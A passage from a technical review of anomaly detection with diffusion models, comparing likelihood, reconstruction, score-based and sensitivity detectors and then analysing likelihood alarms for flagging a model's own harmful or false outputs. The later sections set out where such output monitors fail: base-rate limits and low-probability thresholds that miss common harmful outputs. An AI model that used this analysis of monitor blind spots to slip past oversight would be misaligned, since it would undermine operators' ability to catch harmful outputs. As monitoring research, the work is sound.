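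Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, give an exact formula for when this happens. Let p be the familiar data, q the foreign data, and D_p and D_q the ideal denoisers for each. At any noise level, the average error of D_p on foreign data minus its average error on familiar data is

gap = [error of D_q on q − error of D_p on p] + E_q‖D_p(xₜ) − D_q(xₜ)‖².

The bracket compares how easy the two collections are to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser. It is negative if the foreign data are easier. The last term is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser on the foreign data, and it can't be negative. By Tweedie's formula, this extra error equals bₜ⁴/aₜ² times the average squared difference between the two scores. The ranking inverts when the foreign data are so much easier to denoise that the extra error doesn't offset the difference.

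The Gaussian example in which likelihood failed also shows this. The familiar data come from N(0, 1), which the model fits perfectly, and the foreign data come from N(0, 0.01). Signal and noise have equal weight (aₜ² = bₜ² = ½). The ideal denoiser for the familiar data multiplies each noised value by 0.707, and the one for the foreign data multiplies it by 0.014.

| Data | Denoiser | Squared error per dimension |
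|---|---|---|
| Familiar, N(0, 1) | the model's | 0.5000 |
| Foreign, N(0, 0.01) | the model's | 0.2525 |
| Foreign, N(0, 0.01) | ideal for the foreign data | 0.0099 |

The gap between the foreign and familiar errors is 0.2525 − 0.5 = −0.2475. The foreign data is easier, which lowers its error by 0.5 − 0.0099 = 0.4901, and the mismatch adds back only 0.2525 − 0.0099 = 0.2426. With 3,072 dimensions and averaging over enough noise samples, the errors of familiar items have a standard deviation of only about 0.006, so the AUROC is practically zero. Changing the noise level wouldn't help, because the gap is negative at every level. If the two distributions swap roles, the errors are 0.0099 for familiar data and 0.98 for foreign data, and the detector works perfectly.

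The two terms match the two parts of the entropy identity. When they are summed over all noise levels with the ELBO's weights, the difference in ease becomes the difference in entropy (−2.303 nats per dimension here) and the mismatch becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (1.808). Other weights change the relative sizes of the two terms but don't eliminate either.

Javid and colleagues measured the terms for models of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with SVHN's house numbers as foreign data. They approximated the ideal D_q with a second denoiser trained on house numbers. The house numbers were so much easier to denoise that the mismatch made up only 18% to 51% of the difference. Reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.148 for the CIFAR-10 model and 0.122 for the CIFAR-100 model.

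The slightly older *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion. It proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is a weighted sum of excess denoising errors, and infers that a model's error must on average be larger on foreign data. The theorem is correct, but it compares two denoisers on the same data. In the table above, it guarantees that 0.2525 is larger than 0.0099. A detector uses one denoiser on two kinds of data, so it needs 0.2525 to be larger than 0.5, which it is not. The formula in *DUO*, which Shoushtari also co-wrote, shows that the inference fails.

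### Restoring an image from many noise levels

The best-known reconstruction detector predates this analysis. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, wanted to avoid choosing a single noise level, since too little noise lets the model restore anything and too much lets it restore nothing. Their method has four steps:

1. Add noise to the image at 100 different levels.
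2. Run the sampler from each level down to a clean image.
3. Compare each result with the original in two ways, by squared error and by LPIPS.
4. Express each of the 200 differences in standard deviations from the average for normal images, and take the mean.

LPIPS measures how similar two images look by comparing their features in a separate image classifier. The full procedure runs the denoiser 5,050 times per image. Using 13 starting levels reduces this to 637 runs and lowers the AUROC by only 0.015 on average.

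The average AUROC over 15 pairs of datasets was 0.795. The lowest was 0.503, for faces against their mirror images, which hardly count as anomalies. On six kinds of medical scan, such as chest X-rays and head CTs, models trained on one kind detected the other five with an AUROC of at least 0.993. This task is similar to the earlier example of a knee X-ray given to a model trained on chest X-rays.

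The detector ranked house numbers correctly, but not because of the diffusion model alone. The table gives AUROCs with the training data named first.

| Measure of difference | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CelebA / SVHN | SVHN / CelebA | CIFAR-10 / CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.402 | 0.775 | 0.997 | 0.703 |
| LPIPS | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.505 |
| Both | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.685 |

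Squared error still ranks the first pair backwards, and LPIPS corrects this. Like the likelihood corrections that work, LPIPS uses outside information, in this case from a classifier trained on labelled photographs. But LPIPS by itself can't tell CIFAR-10 photographs from celebrity faces.

### The size and curvature of the score

DiffPath, the detector that Heng and colleagues proposed after finding that the ELBO fails, runs the deterministic sampler backwards, from the image to noise, in ten steps, without restoring the image. At each step it records the noise that the network predicts, which is the score multiplied by −bₜ and describes how fast the image moves along its path. It also records how much this prediction has changed since the previous step, which describes how sharply the path bends.

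The software then sums the entries of both quantities, their squares and their cubes, which gives six numbers per image. It fits a simple density to these numbers for normal images and flags any image with a low density. It can therefore flag unusually small scores as well as unusually large ones, which is useful because the theory behind the method shows only that the scores of two distributions differ, without saying which is larger. The odd powers preserve the signs. A detector using a single number that discards the signs could not distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from their negatives (0.500), while the six numbers gave 0.994.

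DiffPath needs ten runs of the network and only one model for all tasks. A model trained on celebrity faces had an average AUROC of 0.931 over 12 pairs, compared with 0.689 for the ELBO of models trained separately on each normal collection. Its worst pair was CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, at 0.590. A model trained on ImageNet averaged 0.850, so part of the result depends on the choice of training data, which an operator would have to make without seeing the anomalies.

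Heng and colleagues also found that differences in how images are resized can inflate the AUROC, a flaw that could affect many such tests. Their ImageNet model takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, so they had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 images, which blurs them, and shrink the faces, which doesn't. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against faces was 0.999, but the detector was picking up the blur. When they first shrank the faces to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged both collections, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

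Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, reduce the cost further with a single ratio:

T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / κ(x).

The curvature κ is minus the sum of the second derivatives of the log-density in each dimension. The numerator and denominator of T have the same average over the model's own distribution, so T should be close to 1 for typical items in high dimensions. For the N(0, 1) model, T is the mean squared value of an item. It is about 1 for familiar items and 0.01 for foreign ones, so a detector that flags values far from 1 in either direction catches all the foreign items. In this example, though, the log-density depends on the same quantity, so the typicality test would work just as well.

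For real images, the software estimates the curvature from one random direction, which takes about as much compute as another run of the network. It does this at two noise levels, so the total is equivalent to about four runs. The ratio isn't always near 1 in practice, so Barkley and colleagues also fit a density to its values for normal images.

The evaluation of SCOPED used nine of DiffPath's 12 pairs, with the same network and the same careful resizing. SCOPED averaged 0.892 and DiffPath 0.918, compared with 0.652 for the ELBO. On the worst pair, again CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, SCOPED scored 0.477 and DiffPath 0.590. Choosing the best noise level for each pair would have raised SCOPED's score there to 0.768, but that choice requires examples of the anomalies.

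### How many clean images fit the noisy one

EigenScore uses the uncertainty of the restoration. Many clean images could lie under one noised image, and their spread around the average x̂ is the posterior covariance. A formula from 1961, Miyasawa's identity, relates it to the denoiser:

Cov[x₀ | xₜ] = (bₜ²/aₜ) · ∂x̂/∂xₜ.

If very different clean images are possible, a small change in the input shifts the balance between them and changes the restored image a lot. The software therefore shifts the noised image slightly in one direction and then in the opposite direction, runs the denoiser each time, and compares the outputs. It repeats this to find the three directions with the strongest response. The detection score is the sum of the variances in those directions (the leading eigenvalues of the covariance), collected over several noise levels and 20 random draws.

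A pixel with only two normal values, −1 and 1, and a foreign value of 0 shows why this can work when reconstruction fails. With the earlier weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the noisy pixel is often consistent with either normal value, so the denoiser outputs a value between them, close to 0.

| True value | Average squared error | Average posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 (familiar) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
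| 0 (foreign) | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The foreign value looks more normal when ranked by reconstruction error, but posterior variance ranks it correctly. Javid and colleagues prove a general version of this result for data on two parallel sheets with foreign data midway between them. Reconstruction error is lower for the foreign data under heavy noise and higher under light noise, while total posterior variance is higher for the foreign data at every noise level.

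The advantage doesn't extend to all kinds of foreign data. For the N(0, 1) model, the posterior variance is 0.5 per dimension for every input, so EigenScore would give all items the same detection score. Its AUROC on the foreign data from N(0, 0.01) would be 0.5.

Shoushtari and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.869 over 12 pairs, but they chose the noise levels separately for each pair, using validation images that included anomalies. With the same noise levels for every pair, the average was 0.834. The largest drop was from 0.700 to 0.448, for a CIFAR-100 model with celebrity faces as anomalies. Denoising error averaged 0.652 at those fixed noise levels, so the leading eigenvalues still improve detection considerably.

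### Sensitivity inside the network

DUO combines reconstruction error with a similar measure of how strongly an intermediate layer's activations respond when the input changes. DUO includes this second measure because later layers may cancel a response before it reaches the output.

A layer's sensitivity to its input can distinguish foreign inputs from normal ones even when its values can't. Suppose a feature equals x for normal inputs between 0 and 1, and 2(x − 2) for foreign inputs between 2 and 2.5. If the inputs in each group are uniformly distributed, the feature is uniform between 0 and 1 for both groups, so its value is useless for detection. But it changes twice as fast for foreign inputs, and this separates the two groups perfectly.

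For each image, the software changes the noised input slightly in 32 random directions, forwards and backwards, at three noise levels. This takes 192 runs, and another five are needed for the reconstruction errors. The software then sums the three largest eigenvalues of the layer's response, standardises this sum and the reconstruction errors on normal images, and adds the two signals with fixed weights.

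Javid and colleagues chose the layer, noise levels and weights using normal images. For the layer and weights, they used rotated and upside-down copies of these images as stand-ins for anomalies. This again relies on a guess about what anomalies look like, though a fairly loose one. When they used software to select the layer and noise levels with one real collection of foreign images, the average AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920.

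The next table gives their results for all five detectors on the same 12 pairs, with each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA as normal data against the other three. Each test used 500 normal and 500 foreign images of 32 by 32 pixels. The run counts are per image, and SCOPED's total includes each derivative as one run.

| Detector | Network runs | Average AUROC | Worst pair | AUROC on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
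| Negative ELBO | – | 0.584 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.480 |
| Graham and colleagues | 350 | 0.817 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.462 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.784 | SVHN / CelebA | 0.328 |
| SCOPED | 4 | 0.756 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.446 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 0.838 | CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 0.427 |
| DUO, reconstruction only | 5 | 0.704 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.122 |
| DUO, sensitivity only | 192 | 0.856 | CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 0.501 |
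| DUO, both | 197 | 0.897 | CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 0.544 |

DUO corrects the classic failure of likelihood, scoring 0.986 on house numbers (SVHN) under a CIFAR-10 model and 0.839 under a CIFAR-100 model. Unlike most likelihood corrections, it also still performs well on the easy pairs, scoring at least 0.994 with SVHN as the normal data. Sensitivity contributes most on the first task and reconstruction error improves the second, so the two signals complement each other.

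EigenScore and DUO are also the only detectors in the table that do well when the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and the anomalies come from CIFAR-100 (0.880 and 0.876). The two datasets differ mainly in the objects they show. When the datasets are swapped, the scores are only 0.642 and 0.657. All the detectors in the table have difficulty with a model trained on CIFAR-100. With that model, DUO barely beats guessing when the anomalies are celebrity faces, although most people would find it easy to tell faces from animals, plants and household objects.

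The rankings are less convincing because the older detectors' results vary between papers. DiffPath scored 0.979 for faces under its own protocol with SVHN as the normal data, but 0.328 here, with a different network trained on faces. Graham and colleagues reported 0.979 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while Javid and colleagues got 0.944 with the same method. Heng and colleagues got 0.390, which is close to the result for squared error without LPIPS. The detectors also don't all use the same information, since DiffPath uses one face model for every pair and DUO uses a model trained on the normal data.

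*Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models* (Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2025) extends DiffPath by adding reconstruction to the path. It replaces the predicted noise with the error of that prediction and gives more weight to structurally important parts of the image. This raised the average in *DUO*'s tests from 0.784 to 0.810.

DUO also worked on larger images, with an AUROC of 0.999 for both animal faces and microscope images when the model was trained on 256 by 256 pixel faces. On simulated robot movements, it detected random movements almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.997). But when the model had learned from the full training history of a half-trained robot, DUO barely distinguished that robot's final movements from the rest (0.513 to 0.579). Those movements closely resemble part of the normal data, so the low scores reflect overlap between the two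 groups more than a fault in the detector.

### What replaces the score in text

The score describes how the log-density changes when an item changes slightly. The smallest change to a text is replacing one token, so the discrete counterpart of the score is a list of probability ratios pₜ(y)/pₜ(x), where the sequence y differs from x in a single token.

In a masked diffusion model, these ratios reduce to the denoiser's token predictions. Let x be a partly masked text, and let y be the same text with the word v in one of the blanks. Both need the same visible words. In addition, y needs v to be the right word for that blank and the mask to have spared it, which happens with probability 1 − t, while x needs the mask to have covered it, which happens with probability t. So

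pₜ(y)/pₜ(x) = ((1 − t)/t) · p(v | visible words).

In the earlier sentence "She □ fish □ □", the denoiser gives "sells" a probability of 0.90. At a masking level of 0.6, the ratio is (0.4/0.6) × 0.90 = 0.60. In a uniform-noise model such as DiffusionGemma, the neighbours are two texts without masks, such as "She lantern fish" and "She sells fish". Their ratio also comes from the denoiser's token probabilities, through a slightly longer formula.

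A score-based detector for masked text can therefore use only the predicted token distributions. The simplest statistic, the sum of the ratios for one blank, would be useless because it always equals (1 − t)/t, whatever the text. The sum of their squares measures how concentrated the prediction is, much like token entropy. It doesn't depend on which word the mask covers, so it measures the model's confidence and not whether the model was right.

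Reconstruction can be applied directly to text by masking some tokens, having the denoiser predict them, and measuring the negative log-probability of the true ones. The text ELBO is made up of these same terms, so this is a likelihood detector with different weights, and it has the same two-part gap. For the model that writes "ha" with probability 0.6 and "ho" with probability 0.4, the average error is 0.673 nats per token on normal text and 0.511 on text that only repeats "ha". The gap of −0.162 is the sum of −0.673, because the repetitive text is easier to predict, and 0.511, from its mismatch with the model. A detector could instead let the model rewrite the masked parts and use a separate network to compare the meaning of the original and the rewrite, as Graham and colleagues did for images with LPIPS.

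The other image detectors have no direct text version, for the following reasons.

| Detector | What it needs | Obstacle in masked text |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPath | a smooth path from the item to noise | tokens turn into masks in single jumps |
| SCOPED | second derivatives of the log-density | a token sequence has no derivatives |
| EigenScore | the denoiser's response to a tiny change of input | the smallest change is a whole token |
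| DUO | a layer's response to a tiny change of input | the same |

A substitute for EigenScore could fill in one blank and measure how far the predictions for the others move. In the earlier example, "She" and "They" were equally likely in one blank, as were "sells" and "sell" in the next. Filling in "She" should move the probability of "sells" from 0.5 to nearly 1, which would reveal a dependence that the separate predictions don't capture. But each test takes another run of the network, and a long text has many blanks and many candidate words for each.

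The software could also make small changes to the token embeddings, which are continuous. The response would then depend on where the network happens to place each token in the embedding space, much as a density depends on the choice of coordinates.

In 2024, Heng and colleagues named language as a future application of DiffPath, and Barkley and colleagues suggested extending SCOPED to autoregressive models. None of the papers on these five detectors includes a test on text. The easiest models to start with would be those that add Gaussian noise to token embeddings, such as Sigma, because they have a true score and all five methods apply to them without new mathematics.

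## What can likelihood reveal about a model's own outputs?

Almost all the tests so far used images or texts that the model had not generated. But when an operator monitors a chatbot or an image generator, the model that computes the likelihood also generated the item. Its outputs are samples from its own distribution, so nearly all of them fall in its typical set, including most of the harmful ones if harmful outputs are common.

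### Why a model's own outputs look normal

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that when a language model writes a long text one token at a time, the average of −log pₙ(chosen token) approaches the average of H(pₙ). Here pₙ is the model's probability distribution for token n, and H(pₙ) is its entropy. Before the model draws a token, the expected value of −log pₙ(chosen token) is exactly H(pₙ). Some tokens are unusually probable and others unusually improbable, but their deviations from H(pₙ) average out over a long text.

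The tests used GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, two open autoregressive models. For text generated by each model, the average negative log-probability stayed within two standard deviations of the model's entropy. A magazine article and a text by another company's chatbot were several standard deviations less probable than expected from Llama's entropy.

The proof covers only autoregressive models, but the argument should also apply to exact replay of a masked diffusion model, because the sampler there also draws each token from a distribution that the denoiser has just computed. The result would fail if the software adjusted the probabilities before drawing, for example by always taking the top token.

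Text can be bad even when its negative log-probability is close to the entropy. Mudireddy and colleagues found that very long outputs were often repetitive or ungrammatical, yet the two quantities matched as closely as before. In a repeating loop, both are close to zero, so comparing them would not reveal the loop.

Memorised text is a possible exception. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several standard deviations more probable under Llama than expected from the entropy. Text that a model reproduces from memory might therefore be detectable by its unusually high likelihood, although two excerpts are little evidence.

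### How many harmful outputs can the alarm catch?

Suppose an operator samples many outputs to one prompt and flags the least likely fraction *a*. If a fraction *h* of the outputs is harmful, then

share of harmful outputs caught ≤ min(a, h)/h = min(1, a/h).

This limit follows from counting, though none of the papers cited here derives it. An alarm with *a* = 1% flags 100 of 10,000 outputs. If *h* is 30%, 3,000 of the 10,000 are harmful, so even if every flag is correct, the alarm catches only 3.3% of the harmful outputs.

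| Harmful share *h* | Most that a 1% alarm can catch | Outputs to flag to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | at least 81% |
| 30% | 3.3% | at least 27% |
| 5% | 20% | at least 4.5% |
| 1% | 100% | at least 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100% | at least 0.09% |

An alarm that flags only the least likely outputs is most limited when an attack usually succeeds. If a prompt produces harmful outputs 90% of the time, those outputs are normal for that prompt. A detector that recognises harmful content can flag that 90%, but an alarm set to flag the least likely 1% of the prompt's outputs will miss nearly all the harmful ones.

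In the last two rows, the limit allows full detection but does not guarantee it. If likelihood is unrelated to harm, the alarm catches 1% of the harmful outputs on average, and if harmful outputs tend to be more probable than other outputs, it catches fewer.

The 1% of outputs with the lowest likelihood may also contain nothing of interest. A typical 1,000-token text from the earlier "ha" and "ho" model has about 400 "ho" tokens. The 1% alarm flags texts with roughly 436 or more "ho" tokens, which differ from the others only by chance.

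An operator could instead set one threshold for all prompts. The limit then applies to the traffic as a whole, where *h* is usually much smaller, and the alarm may flag far more than 1% of the answers to a particular prompt. But answers to open-ended requests have lower likelihood than answers to simple factual questions, so the alarm would flag many poems and few answers that name the capital of France.

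### The best possible detector

The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies here as it did to unfamiliar data, so the best detector of harmful outputs ranks them by

r(x) = p(x | harmful) / p(x | acceptable).

Low likelihood ranks outputs in the same order as *r* only if *r* depends solely on an output's likelihood under the distribution of acceptable outputs and falls as that likelihood rises. Järve and colleagues derive this condition for unfamiliar data. It holds, for example, when anomalies are uniformly distributed.

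The harmful distribution could also be a flattened version of the acceptable one, with p(x | harmful) proportional to p(x | acceptable)^β and β between 0 and 1. Flagging the outputs with the lowest likelihood is then the best possible way to detect harmful ones. Garbled text from a faulty sampler could resemble this case. If β is greater than 1, harmful outputs are concentrated on the most probable texts, and the same method ranks outputs in exactly the wrong order. This could happen with a stock harmful answer that the model gives in almost the same words each time.

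Rarity seems as if it should help, since a well-trained model seldom produces harmful text. The effect is small, as it was for rare house numbers among photographs. Suppose the text alone determines whether an output is harmful, and let H_harm and H_acc be the entropies of the harmful and the acceptable outputs. Then the average log-likelihoods under the model are

harmful: ln h − H_harm  
acceptable: ln(1 − h) − H_acc.

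If one output in 1,000 is harmful, rarity lowers the log-likelihood of a harmful output by only 6.9 nats (ln 0.001 ≈ −6.9). If answers are 200 tokens long, with an entropy of 0.9 nats per token for harmful answers and 1.0 for acceptable ones, the average log-likelihood is −186.9 for harmful answers and −200.0 for acceptable ones. The harmful answers therefore look more normal despite being rare.

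Short, standard refusals would change the result. If almost all acceptable answers are refusals with a total entropy of 10 nats, their average log-likelihood is about −10, and the harmful answers at −187 are easy to flag. But the alarm would also flag a long, safe answer, because it would be detecting length and variety, which correlate with harm only for prompts that the model nearly always refuses.

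Li and colleagues give a similar example for images. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common. Each dog breed then has a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so a detector would rate every dog as 100 times more anomalous than a cat. If the aim is to find things that are neither dogs nor cats, the detector should use the total probability of each species. Similarly, a detector for text would add up the probabilities of all phrasings of an answer, as in the earlier example of the shop's opening time.

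### Which prompt and which model to score with

We can compute an output's likelihood under the prompt that produced it, under a neutral prompt such as an empty one, or under a reference model. The table shows invented log-likelihoods for two 100-token answers, one with dangerous instructions and one with a recipe. The reference model was trained only on acceptable answers.

| Scored under | Dangerous instructions | Recipe |
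|---|---|---|
| Prompt given | −150 | −150 |
| Neutral prompt | −240 | −240 |
| Reference model, prompt given | −230 | −152 |

Each text is a natural answer to its own prompt, and under those prompts the two look equally normal. Both are much less probable under a neutral prompt, because a model rarely writes either text without being asked. The difference between the first two rows, 90 nats for each text, measures how closely the answer fits its prompt and does not indicate harm.

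The reference model separates the two, with a difference from the first row of 80 nats for the instructions and 2 for the recipe. There is a mathematical reason for this. The generating model's distribution is a mixture of harmful and acceptable outputs, so

p(x)/p(x | acceptable) = 1 − h + h·r(x).

The right side rises with *r*, so this ratio ranks outputs in the same order as the best detector. None of the cited papers applies the formula to a model's own harmful outputs, but it needs only the definition of *h*. The formula also reverses the usual criterion, because an output is suspicious when the generating model gives it a *higher* likelihood than the reference does.

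The method is unreliable when harm is rare. For an output with *r* = 10, the log of the ratio is 1.31 if *h* is 30% but only 0.009 if *h* is 0.1%. Noise in an ELBO estimate would hide a difference that small, so only outputs with a very large *r* would stand out. Any other difference between the two models changes the ratio too. If the reference is worse at French, for example, French answers will look suspicious. Someone must also decide which training examples are acceptable.

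*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) describes most earlier corrections to likelihood as ratios against a stand-in for the unknown anomalies. *FLatS* (2023) uses public text collections such as Wikipedia as the stand-in. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) notes that any such stand-in reflects someone's subjective idea of what the anomalies are like. This matters less for harmful outputs, since people define harm anyway.

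There is little evidence on how much the prompt matters for diffusion models. In the closest test, Järve and colleagues computed the likelihood of classifier features with and without a class label. The label changed the AUROC by less than 0.002 with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the normal data. With ImageNet-200, it lowered the AUROC from 0.522 to 0.500 on similar anomalies and from 0.638 to 0.607 on distant ones. A class label carries much less information than a written prompt, so these results are weak evidence about chatbots.

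### Removed concepts and rare images

Developers sometimes modify an image model so that it no longer generates a certain concept, such as nudity or a painter's style. This might make images of that concept very improbable under the modified model. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick et al., 2024) tested nine removal methods on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, with six concepts including churches and parachutes.

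They searched for starting noise, called a seed, from which the modified model would reproduce a given image of the removed concept. They found seeds that gave close copies, then computed how probable these seeds were under the Gaussian distribution that the sampler normally draws from. Their measure, relative distance, divides the gap in likelihood between these seeds and real random noise by the corresponding gap for ordinary photographs. A value near 1 means that the removed concept is about as likely as ordinary photographs, and they illustrate successful removal with a value of 43. The highest value they measured was 2.49, for parachutes, and some values were below 1.

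This is good evidence that the methods leave the concept in the model, but the relative distance is not the likelihood of the image, because it omits the second term in the probability-flow formula, which accounts for how much the flow stretches the space. The seeds of ordinary photographs also differ from random noise, and the larger that difference is, the smaller the ratio.

A more basic problem with seed likelihood for an operator is that the software draws each generated image's seed at random from the Gaussian, so nearly every seed has a typical likelihood whatever the image shows. If a modified model produced an image of a removed concept, that image's seed would almost certainly look normal.

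*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of concept removal: steering the model away from a concept when a prompt names it, and making the model less likely to generate the concept at all. After the first kind, the concept can still appear in other contexts. An image of a church might then have a low likelihood under the prompt "a church" but a normal one under a neutral prompt, so the choice of prompt could determine whether the image is flagged.

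An older study, *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, 2022), tested whether likelihood picks out rare images. The researchers computed a diffusion model's likelihood for 2,000 real ImageNet photographs and compared it with two measures of how isolated each photograph is in an image classifier's feature space. The likelihood correlated poorly with both.

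They then steered the diffusion model towards rare-looking images and scored the results with DenseFlow, a normalizing flow. A lower negative log-likelihood means the image is more probable.

| Images | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 3.4 |
| Ordinary diffusion samples | 3.3 |
| Samples steered to look rare | 2.8 |
| Sketches | 1.2 |

The model rarely generates such images without steering. With ordinary sampling, Sehwag and colleagues needed about 17 days on one graphics processor to get 5,000 images in the rarest of three ranges, and 2 days for the most common. Yet the flow scored the steered images as more normal than ordinary samples. "Rare" here means unusual by a classifier's features, so the result shows that likelihood and those features differ on which images are unusual. It doesn't show that the likelihoods are wrong.

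### Is low likelihood the answer to the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that most out-of-distribution detectors do not measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Detectors based on a classifier's features measure whether those features are unusual, and detectors based on its confidence measure whether the choice of label is uncertain. For example, they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, and a feature-based detector had an AUROC of only 0.537.

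They make the same objection to generative models, which supply only p(x). A user wants the probability that an item is anomalous given what it looks like, and that depends on p(x | anomalous)/p(x). Stretching the space changes p(x) but not this ratio, because both densities change by the same factor.

Li, Lu and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Its denoising loss detected iNaturalist's species photographs fairly well but failed badly on a collection of textures. The model often restored noised textures accurately although it had never trained on that collection. The case against generative models is the less prominent part of their argument, since the conference version of the paper, *Position* (2025), has a narrower title and an abstract that covers only supervised classifiers.

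The objection also applies to typicality, because the result depends on which property one checks. In 3,072 dimensions, samples from a standard Gaussian have a length of about 55 and an average coordinate close to 0. Checking only the average would fail to flag the origin, even though its length is 0, and checking only the length would fail to flag the point whose coordinates are all 1, even though its average is 55 standard deviations too high.

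The best reply accepts the formula but disputes how much follows from it. Zhang and Wischik had already argued in 2022 that low likelihood is a reasonable test for outliers, items that would be surprising under the distribution of normal data. They also argued that detecting a second distribution requires a ratio. Järve and colleagues, who do not address the critique directly, add that density works if the data are represented suitably. Their results support this for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet-200, where likelihood performed close to chance.

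Some failures also come from flawed benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that counted one of the model's training classes as anomalous. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as complementary to the critique, since repairing a benchmark does not remove the mismatch between the two questions.

The critique is stronger for a model's own outputs than for foreign data, because harmful and acceptable outputs come from the same distribution and a better estimate of that distribution can't separate them. But the operator can collect and label examples of harmful outputs, which isn't possible when the anomalies are unknown. A classifier trained on those labels directly estimates the likelihood ratio between harmful and acceptable outputs.

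Training on labelled examples also has limits. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the two normal classes. A detector trained on known kinds of harm may similarly miss new kinds.

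### How often is an alarm correct?

In the earlier example of rare anomalies, a false positive rate of 20% left only about one correct flag in 267. A much better detector still raises mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful outputs, wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones, and one output in 1,000 is harmful. Among a million outputs:

| | Harmful | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 1,000 | 999,000 |
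| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms are correct, or about 1.8%. Zhang and Wischik give the general formula. If a fraction *h* of items is anomalous and the evidence has a likelihood ratio LR, the probability that a flagged item is anomalous is

1 / (1 + (1 − h)/(h · LR)).

Here LR is 0.90/0.05 = 18. With the same detector and *h* = 30%, 89% of alarms would be correct. The detector would flag 30.5% of all outputs, far more than an alarm that flags only the least likely 1%.

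The 90% in this example is high compared with published detectors. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers on three collections of unfamiliar images. When their simplest confidence-based detector wrongly flagged 5% of normal images, it caught only about a third of the unfamiliar ones on average. At those rates, with one anomaly in 1,000, about one alarm in 150 would be correct.

Lowering the false positive rate increases the share of alarms that are correct much more than catching the last few harmful outputs does. In the example, raising detection from 90% to 100% increases that share only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Keeping detection at 90% and cutting the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.09% would increase it to half.

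## Do these signals flag false text, malformed images and failing robot actions?

A likelihood alarm is weakest when it compares many outputs generated from the same prompt, since nearly all of them are typical of the model. An operator looking for mistakes compares answers to different prompts, where the alarm has a better chance of catching them. When a model hasn't learned the answer, it often spreads its probability over several candidates, so whichever one it generates has a low probability.

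Diffusion language models need a check for false text. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan compared them with autoregressive models of matching architecture, size and pretrained weights. The diffusion models hallucinated more often, writing fluent text that was false or unsupported.

### Scoring a signal by the answers it discards

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of uncertainty signals. It covers three masked models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (LLaDA-1.5, Dream and ReFusion) and the uniform-noise model DiffusionGemma. The models were tested on eight question answering, summarization and translation datasets, with 819 to 2,000 test items each. Software checked the answers to multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, and trained scoring networks graded the other outputs, so a low grade can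 also mean a clumsy translation.

Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves when the software discards those that a signal rates as most uncertain. The PRR averages this improvement over all cuts up to half of the answers and divides it by the improvement from a perfect ordering. It is 0 for random discarding, 1 for perfect discarding, and negative for a signal that rates the good answers as most uncertain.

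For example, if four of ten answers are wrong, a signal might discard five answers in this order: wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right.

| Answers discarded | Share correct, random order | Share correct, perfect order | Share correct, this signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

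The average gain over random order is 0.255 for the perfect order and 0.128 for the signal, so the PRR is about 0.50.

### The ELBO against signals from the generation itself

The next table gives mean PRRs over the eight datasets. The software estimated each ELBO from 16 random draws. This form of the ELBO needs a mask symbol, which DiffusionGemma doesn't have.

| Signal | What it measures | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
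|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | bound on the answer's log-likelihood | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.16 | – |
| ELBO per token | the same, divided by length | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.15 | – |
| Commit probability | average log-probability of each token when the sampler fixes it | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Trajectory entropy | average entropy over all passes and positions | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
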